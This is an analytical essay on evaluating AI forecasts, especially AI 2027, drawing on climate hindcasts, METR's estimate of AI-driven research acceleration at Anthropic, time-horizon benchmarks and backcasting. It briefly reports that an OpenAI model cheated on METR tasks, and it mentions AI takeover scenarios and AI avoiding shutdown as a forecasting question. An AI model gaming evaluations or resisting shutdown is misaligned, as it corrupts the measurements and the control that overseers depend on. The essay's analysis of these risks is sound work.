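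Graders can also commit themselves by stating what would change each verdict. The scorecard's author, for example, will change the verdict on open models from "wrong" back to "open" if closed models pull more than about 18 months ahead and stay there for two generations in a row. This is much better than leaving the matter to later judgement, but the author chose "wrong" because the gap was three to six months, and would still keep that verdict if the gap grew to a year. The author also wrote the criterion two years after the essay, with the evidence already in view, so it can constrain future grades but not the first one.

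Even good criteria can't separate errors in a forecast's reasoning from errors in its inputs. If the forecast has a working model, we can separate them directly by replacing the inputs with the actual values and checking whether the model then gives the right answer.

### Correcting the inputs: seventeen climate projections

Climate scientists have done this more thoroughly than anyone in AI. They split a projection of global warming into two parts, as does McKitrick (2020), a critic of climate models. One is the forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. The other is how much the planet warms in response. The response depends on physics, but the forcing depends largely on how much people emit, which climate scientists don't claim they can predict.

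Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published from 1970 onwards. They first compared the predicted warming with the warming that occurred after publication, up to 2017 at the latest. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they converted to the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

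Implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

Ten of the 17 projections passed the first test and 14 passed the second:

| | Passed after correction | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed before correction** | 9 | 1 |
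| **Failed before correction** | 5 | 2 |

The most famous of the five forecasts that the correction made consistent with observations is the middle scenario of a 1988 study by James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. It predicted about 54% more warming than occurred, and its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so its warming per unit of forcing was still roughly 21% too high. The wrong forcing therefore explains about half of the error, and the rest is within the uncertainty of the observations.

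The correction is more credible because it made one projection fail, the only one that had passed without it. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was among the most accurate on temperature, but Gavin Schmidt (2019) explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future* that Mitchell had overestimated how strongly the climate responds and underestimated the forcing, and the two errors cancelled out. Unlike an excuse, the correction can worsen a forecaster's record as well as improve it. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction.

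The method assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, so it works badly when forcing changes irregularly. Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing stays almost constant after 2000, failed both tests even though it came from the same model as the others. The real forcing is also not known precisely, which makes the second test easier to pass. A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider failed both tests too, but in that case the fault was in the model, which left out some of the relevant physics. Schneider later redid the calculation and got a much more accurate answer.

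In the comments under Schmidt's article, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. said the study confirmed what had long been obvious, that Hansen's forecasts predicted too much warming. Another commenter compared Hansen to a doctor who estimates the risk of cancer from smoking one or two packs a day, and who isn't wrong if the patient smokes one and a half. Both have a point, because Pielke is judging the forecasts and the other commenter is judging the model behind them. Hansen's model was sound, but anyone who had planned for the warming in his middle scenario would have prepared for too much. The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* avoids choosing between these standards by plotting past projections against time and also against forcing.

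AI forecasts need the same two grades, but it is harder to decide which wrong inputs to excuse. Climate scientists can leave emissions to economists, but Cotra had to forecast algorithmic progress herself because her date depended on it. Correcting that input afterwards therefore vindicates her framework but not her date. The climate study also had decades of measured warming to check its corrected projections against, whereas Crox's rerun of Davidson's model produced only a new forecast, which nobody can check yet.

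"What 2026 Looks Like" can't be rerun because it has no equations. Situational Awareness can be partly rerun by replacing Aschenbrenner's growth rates with measured ones, but this doesn't test his judgement about how much effective compute an AI would need to do a researcher's job.

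## What happens when a core assumption is measured directly?

AI 2027 depends on the assumption that AI speeds up AI research, which people can test before 2027. Several groups have tried to measure this effect since 2025. Their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, mostly because they measured different things. In November 2026, one of these measurements led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts by years within a week.

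### From a slowdown to a twelvefold gain

The first careful measurement went against the assumption. In spring 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the trial in detail. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, each an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. After adjusting for the estimates, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

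The developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive, but their tasks took 19% longer with it, so they overstated their speed with AI by about 40% (1.2 × 1.19 ≈ 1.43). The trial covered only experts on mature projects, and its AI tools are long out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Most later figures are estimates of that kind, because few programmers will now work without AI for the sake of an experiment. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. In a survey of 130 Anthropic employees the same month, the median estimate was a factor of 4, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thought this somewhat high.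 If people still overestimated as much as the developers in the trial, a reported factor of 4 would really be about 2.8, and a reported 2 about 1.4.

Counting code avoids self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code a day as before coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for research. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, and extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

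Kwa also considered the case in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, a researcher's output could then at most double, because coding used to take half the day, and the researcher would have no use for eight times as much code. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him.

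The AI research speedup is a different quantity from these figures and is usually much smaller. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. This is partly because better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

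METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the overall pace of progress more directly. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

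To estimate the rate of progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look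 faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The unreleased models mattered to this result. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that with only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. A single jump would be much weaker evidence for a feedback loop than a lasting change in the rate.

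Similar doubts had arisen in the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, reported that Anthropic's April estimate of its own acceleration was either 1.86 or 4.28, depending on where the analyst placed the bend in the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether the jump was a single data point or the result of more training compute. METR had several more data points and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

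### How much of the acceleration was due to AI?

METR's estimate of AI's share is much less certain than its estimate of the rate. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". METR had ruled out one alternative cause, training compute, and found interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since.

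This method can easily overstate AI's contribution, because it may attribute to AI the effects of causes the researchers overlooked. The 2025 trial avoided that problem by assigning access to AI at random. But it measured tasks lasting only an hour or two, and a year-long trial in which half of Anthropic's staff work without AI is unlikely. The investigation had no comparison group, but it measured something much closer to what the forecast depends on.

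The staff surveys can't fill that gap. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

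METR also listed reasons why its estimate of the rate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the pace could increase further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no significant shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and its view had changed several times during the investigation.

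Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

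Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" and mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. That concern is fair in general, but METR contradicted Anthropic on the main point, saying that the company's public risk report understated the speedup from AI. That report, released in August, had described the speedup as significant but less than a factor of 2. The private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own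 early-warning threshold.

### Why one measurement moved the forecasts by years

Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The project also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence but name METR's report as the biggest single influence.

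They first separated AI's contribution from the total acceleration, which they put at 1.7. A simple calculation gives the same figure:

AI-driven speedup = 1 + AI's share × (total acceleration − 1)

With a share of 80% and a total of 1.9, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. Other values that METR considered possible give quite different answers:

| Total acceleration | If AI caused 50% of it | If AI caused 80% of it |
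|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

The speedup of 1.7 applies to AI progress as a whole, unlike the 4s and 12s in the staff surveys. If making engineers 1.6 times as fast adds only 15% to 20% to the pace of progress, adding 70% requires AI to help researchers far more than that. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as getting four hours of work from its staff in every hour, but said that convincing evidence of this would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

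The authors then used the new figure in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
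| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but nearly all the new evidence comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress in the past year was unusually fast, several of the dates will be too early.

The first row shows how much weight the authors gave METR's measurement. In their August model, a speedup of 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, but they kept the model's inputs and discarded the simulations that didn't match METR's result. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May, because that rules out some of the simulations with the fastest growth.

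Discarding simulations makes sense if the measurement is much more reliable than the model. Suppose instead that the 4% was a reasonable starting estimate, and that METR was five times as likely to report its result if the true speedup was at least 1.7 as if it was lower. The chance of such a speedup would then rise only to about 17%. It would reach 50% only if METR was 24 times as likely to report that result. The forecasters have revised their model so often that they have good reason to distrust the 4%, but a reader who trusts METR's attribution less than they do should revise the date less.

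### Five months ahead, after a score of 65%

If METR is right, the authors say, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which doesn't reach this level until about April 2027. That date is consistent with the scenario's research speedup of 1.9 at the end of 2026, because the speedup covers only algorithms, while METR's figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power.

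The length of the lead depends on the method of converting one figure into the other. If algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress, AI has to make them improve about 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast to raise the overall pace by 70%. The scenario reaches those levels around the turn of the year, so this rough conversion gives a lead closer to two months than five.

Nine months earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, and had scored the research speedup at only 17%. Being five months ahead in November 2026, 19 months after the scenario's publication, would mean covering 24 months of the story in 19, a pace of about 126%. The research speedup, which had been the worst-performing prediction, is now ahead of schedule, at least by the authors' own comparison.

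The two results are compatible because most of the predictions behind the 65% were unrelated to how much AI helps researchers. The February score for the speedup was also partly a guess, so some of the apparent change since then may come from better measurement rather than faster research.

### Did forecasters react too strongly?

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but worried that some people were moving theirs too far because of one report. He asked whether forecasters were really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on the graph of Anthropic's index. He still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

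Zvi also complained that forecasters should have changed their minds sooner. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Zvi had already taken such statements seriously, so METR's figure changed his view only a little. This is a good objection to a three-year revision, because a rise from 1.5 to 1.7 is small compared with METR's uncertainty. Forecasters who moved that far must have given Anthropic's estimate little weight.

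There was some reason to discount Anthropic's claim, since a company's account of its own progress is less reliable than an outside investigation. But METR's result was most useful as a check on what Anthropic had already said. A forecaster who had given the claim even odds of being roughly right would have updated their forecast part of the way in September and the rest of the way in November.

### Evidence from other companies

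Naam argues that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show far shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. He cites the OpenAI figures on task length described earlier and Google's data on how its staff use AI. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published anything as detailed.

Naam and METR could both be right. Naam's evidence is about how much work AI can do alone, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI can save researchers a lot of time without being able to finish a long project by itself, which a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do. If Naam is right, the weak point in the new forecasts is the assumption that AI will go from assisting researchers to replacing them within about a year.

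### The links nobody has measured

A speedup of 1.7 is far below the 25 that AI 2027's forecast gives for a Superhuman AI Researcher, let alone the 2,000 it gives for superintelligence. How long it would take to close the gap depends on how the speedup grows, and two data points aren't enough to establish that. The authors' figures are 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November. If the part above 1 keeps growing by the same factor, from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, the speedup reaches 5 in July 2027. If it keeps growing by the same amount, 0.5 every six months, the speedup reaches 5 in early 2030.

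How soon superintelligence arrives depends partly on whether AI's gains outpace the rising difficulty of research. One of the methods in the November revision, a simple model by Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps accelerating its own improvement without needing more chips. METR's analysis of bottlenecks is relevant to that condition but isn't public.

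Research taste hasn't been measured directly either. The capabilities index doesn't isolate it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its AI is still worse than people at choosing research goals. Even if AI catches up, someone would still have to measure how much faster research becomes. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers by 2027. No such AI existed, so they could only give opinions.

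Superintelligence also requires AI to surpass people at work other than research. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its 1.9 figure is weak evidence of how quickly AI is improving at politics or running a factory.

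## What does working backwards from an outcome show?

Backcasting starts from a future outcome and works back to what must be true at each earlier date for that outcome to happen. It can show that an outcome is out of reach by a certain date, or that it depends on something nobody has arranged yet, but it can't show how likely the outcome is. Hindcasting is a different method that runs a model on past data.

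John Robinson coined the term in 1982 for a method of analysing energy policy. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) explains that he was building on the "backwards-looking analysis" of the energy analyst Amory Lovins. *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (Robinson, 1990) recommends the method for studies looking 20 to 100 years ahead. The analyst sets objectives, turns them into targets and constraints, describes the present system, and states which outside conditions to take as given. The analyst then builds a path between the present and the end state and examines its effects.

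According to a passage quoted by The Cynefin Company, Robinson wanted to know whether a desirable future was physically feasible and how people could reach it. Analysts also work back from futures they want to avoid (Kok, 2011), so the method suits AI 2027 too.

Damsø and his co-authors worked backwards from a 2050 in which the Danish region of Zealand runs entirely on its own renewable energy. Left unchecked, the region's energy demand would reach 187 petajoules by then, but local renewable sources could supply only 129. Efficiency measures could cut demand to 75. The region therefore can't reach its goal without large savings. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone will make them.

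By the conjunction rule, an outcome can't be more probable than any condition it requires. But even if one of those conditions is certain, the outcome could still have any probability.

### Three working weeks by the end of 2026

In the typical run that Lifland and Kokotajlo used in their February grading, AI must reach a time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80% success by the end of 2026 for a superhuman coder to arrive on AI 2027's schedule.

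METR's chart reaches 4 hours at that success rate with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model of April 2026, according to Naam. The number of doublings still needed was:

log₂(120 / 4) ≈ 4.9

About nine months of the year remained, so each doubling could take at most 9 / 4.9, or 1.8 months.

The observed pace is about half as fast. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months. That figure is for 50% success, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in early 2025, and comparing it with Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of about 3.4 months, though METR enlarged its set of tasks in between.

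| Doubling time from April 2026 | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Date it reaches 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19 hours | Late November 2027 |
| 3.4 months | 25 hours | Late August 2027 |
| 1.8 months | 120 hours | End of 2026 |

At either observed pace, AI reaches a time horizon of three working weeks (120 hours) between eight and eleven months late. Later evidence doesn't suggest that it caught up. Naam converts scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into time horizons and finds them 33 times as long as the 16-minute tasks that OpenAI's AI completes in real work inside the company. That implies a time horizon of about 9 hours in October. To reach 120 hours by the end of December, it would have had to double every 16 days.

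The requirement depends on the model. In the AI Futures Model, it is about a year, or 2,000 working hours, and reaching that would take nine doublings from April, or one a month. A forecaster who works backwards still has to choose a curve, which means taking a side in the dispute about whether doublings get easier.

### When the measure stops working

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an AI's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finding the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This works only if there are enough tasks near that length. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long.

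The uncertainty was already large in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

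In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some of its tasks. Metavert reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

The test is therefore more reliable for disconfirming AI 2027 than for confirming it. METR can measure an 80% time horizon of 4 hours, which is far too short to pass the test. But if an AI had reached 120 hours, METR's old tasks could not have confirmed it.

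A doubling may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Above that, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is some evidence against the idea that each doubling is easier than the last, at least up to the lengths in METR's set. It also means that part of the rapid growth since 2024 came from crossing the easier range.

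METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that AI is weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

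### A substitute from real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures the share of real research tasks that AI agents complete on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures don't include an 80% time horizon, but METR's method gives a rough one. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups, and assume that the log-odds of success fall by an equal amount with each doubling in length:

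| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 14 hours | 4.9 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The length of task that OpenAI's agents could finish 23% of the time doubled about every three months, a little faster than on METR's tasks, while the length they could finish 80% of the time hardly grew. The agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolated from only two groups of tasks, but the October figure matches the 16 minutes that Naam reports.

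This matters for AI 2027 because the scenario requires 80% success. It doesn't refute the scenario, since Lifland and Kokotajlo meant tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. The people METR times are new to the project, and an expert who knows it might finish up to ten times as fast. Still, a superhuman coder would have to do the real work of an AI company, and AI is much further from completing three-week tasks of that kind than METR's tasks suggest.

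### A missed step or a missed outcome?

Two other requirements that the authors listed for the end of 2026 look much better:

| Requirement in AI 2027 | Latest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research speedup of 1.9 | 1.9 to 2.2, converted from METR's estimate at Anthropic | Met, if METR is right |
| $55 billion in annualised revenue at the leading company | About $65 billion at Anthropic in September | Met |
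| 80% time horizon of three working weeks | 4 hours in April, perhaps 9 in October | Far behind |

If AI can nearly double the pace of research with a time horizon of hours, then the speedup doesn't require a horizon of three working weeks, which was a step on one path to it. A strict backcast would include only conditions that every path must meet. The conditions in this backcast came from a typical run of a model, so missing one is evidence against that run and only weaker evidence against the scenario.

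The missed step could matter more in the future, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to finish long projects alone. The time horizon may therefore be a poor guide to the speedup so far but a better guide to when AI will reach that milestone. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also question how much of the speedup AI caused. According to Naam, they find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration.

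### Working back from a normal technology

The best-known rival to AI 2027 is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month. They expect AI to change the world over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did, while people remain in control. They argue that after AI methods improve, companies still have to build useful products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around electric motors, which took decades.

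Suppose that, as in this account, AI is everywhere in 2046 but no sudden break has occurred. For that to happen, AI must remain less reliable at messy work than on tests, or organisations must be slow to use it even where it is reliable. The speed-up in AI research must also hit limits, such as the need for real-world trials, before it becomes self-reinforcing. And people must keep control of important decisions even when handing them to AI would be cheaper.

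Evidence from 2026 supports the first of these. Epoch AI gave six AI systems real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that an AI with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company can retry the tasks the AI sometimes completes, but it still needs people for those the AI never completes. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models.

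Adoption is harder to reconcile with the essay. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% in the first half of 2026, which means an eightfold rise each year and a doubling every four months. Suppose that in the world of 2046, AI revenue is 10% of today's world output of about $120 trillion. (Narayanan and Kapoor give no such figure.) Starting from Todd's count of $100 billion in July 2026:

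log₂(12,000 / 100) ≈ 6.9 doublings

If the growth takes 20 years, revenue doubles every 2.9 years. At the recent pace, the same growth would take a little over two years. The slow account therefore requires revenue growth to fall to about a ninth of its recent pace.

So each account depends on a trend changing. AI 2027 required time horizons to grow about twice as fast as they had, while Narayanan and Kapoor's account requires revenue to grow much more slowly. The slowdown in revenue is easier to believe. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic's recent growth continued, its revenue would equal world output in early 2028, so growth must slow soon. But it could slow only after AI has taken over much of the economy's office work, which would be too late for Narayanan and Kapoor's account to hold. Revenue can also grow quickly while only a few kinds of worker use AI heavily, so it overstates how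 far AI has spread.

### Where the two accounts agree

In November 2025, both groups of authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. They expect AI to pass most existing benchmarks soon but think it may keep failing at some mundane tasks. They also agree that strong AGI may not arrive this decade, that nobody has solved alignment, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

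Much of the news about AI therefore can't decide between them. Both accounts are compatible with a record benchmark score, and so is an AI agent that fails at a simple errand. They part over the following:

| Question | AI 2027 requires | AI as Normal Technology requires |
|---|---|---|
| What happens as AI speeds up research? | Each gain brings the next one sooner | Gains run into limits outside the AI company |
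| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over? | Yes, to research taste and then to most other work | Only slowly, with much learning on the job |
| Does slow adoption matter? | Hardly, because AI companies are the users who matter most | Yes, it limits the effect of every advance |
| Who makes the important decisions? | AI, once its advice is better | People, through law and custom as well as choice |

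The third row shows why the two groups can draw different conclusions from the same slow adoption. In AI 2027, only one company has to adopt AI fully before superintelligence, and that company, OpenBrain, built the AI. A hospital that takes ten years to install new software is evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of hospitals, but it is barely relevant to OpenBrain.

The second row is the easiest to test now. METR's new tasks, which ask AI to design evaluations or judge arguments, are a reasonable start. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor called such tests a welcome change and wasn't surprised that AI fell short on them. If AI improves at them as quickly as it did at programming, his account will be hard to defend. The first row matters more, but much of the evidence on it is inside AI companies. In Mother Jones, Cotra agrees that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity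 and quality of concrete evidence".

### How much could the next few years settle?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that tested Bio Anchors' inputs, looked for evidence that would bring the two sides closer to agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 AI experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants discussed one another's arguments and proposed questions whose answers might change their minds.

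Neither group changed its forecast much. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best near-term questions was whether an independent evaluator would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20.

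Part of the reason is that when both sides think an event equally likely, its result can't be expected to bring them closer, however important it is. Suppose both give an event a 50% chance. The worried person would move from 20% to 30% if it happened and to 10% if it didn't, while the sceptic would move from 0.5% to 1% or to 0%. The gap between them starts at 19.5 points and becomes either 29 or 10, which averages 19.5. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about the answer in advance, and the joint statement shows that these two groups expect to see many of the same things before strong AGI arrives.

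The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. This suggests that they disagree largely about pace, as AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology do. A test of pace, such as the required doubling time, is therefore more useful than asking whether AI will ever be dangerous, although it can't show what happens after AI takes over research.

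### Plans and sets of scenarios

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and three others, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". A plan recommends a course of action, so the pace score that its authors gave AI 2027 would be the wrong way to judge it, and Robinson's question about feasibility fits better. A plan with a target year is a backcast only if the planners chose the end state first and derived the earlier steps from it. Many plans instead start from what governments could do now. Only a backcast can reveal that a necessary step should already have happened.

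The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) developed its scenarios by working forwards. Its team cut the 25 parameters mentioned earlier to nine by keeping those that had distinct causes and effects. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone. Each remaining parameter became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types.

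These judgements matter a great deal because ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 sets, a quarter of the total. One judgement was that the United States and China wouldn't escalate their AI rivalry unless AI could automate AI research. That is questionable, since governments could start a race merely because they expect automation. It also rules out a world in which AI is a normal technology and the two countries race anyway. CFG left out other combinations that it accepted were plausible, because they were less useful to policymakers.

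A forward exercise of this kind can still help with backcasting. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises planners to identify a range of futures before choosing one to work back from, because backcasting doesn't encourage people to imagine alternatives. It adds that people can be too optimistic even when they work backwards.

CFG's nine questions could then serve as a checklist. The takeover in AI 2027 requires that AI can automate AI research and that nobody has a reliable method of alignment. Of the 512 combinations of answers, 128, or a quarter, meet both conditions before any are discarded. This doesn't mean the takeover has a 25% chance, because the combinations aren't equally likely and AI might not take over even in those 128.
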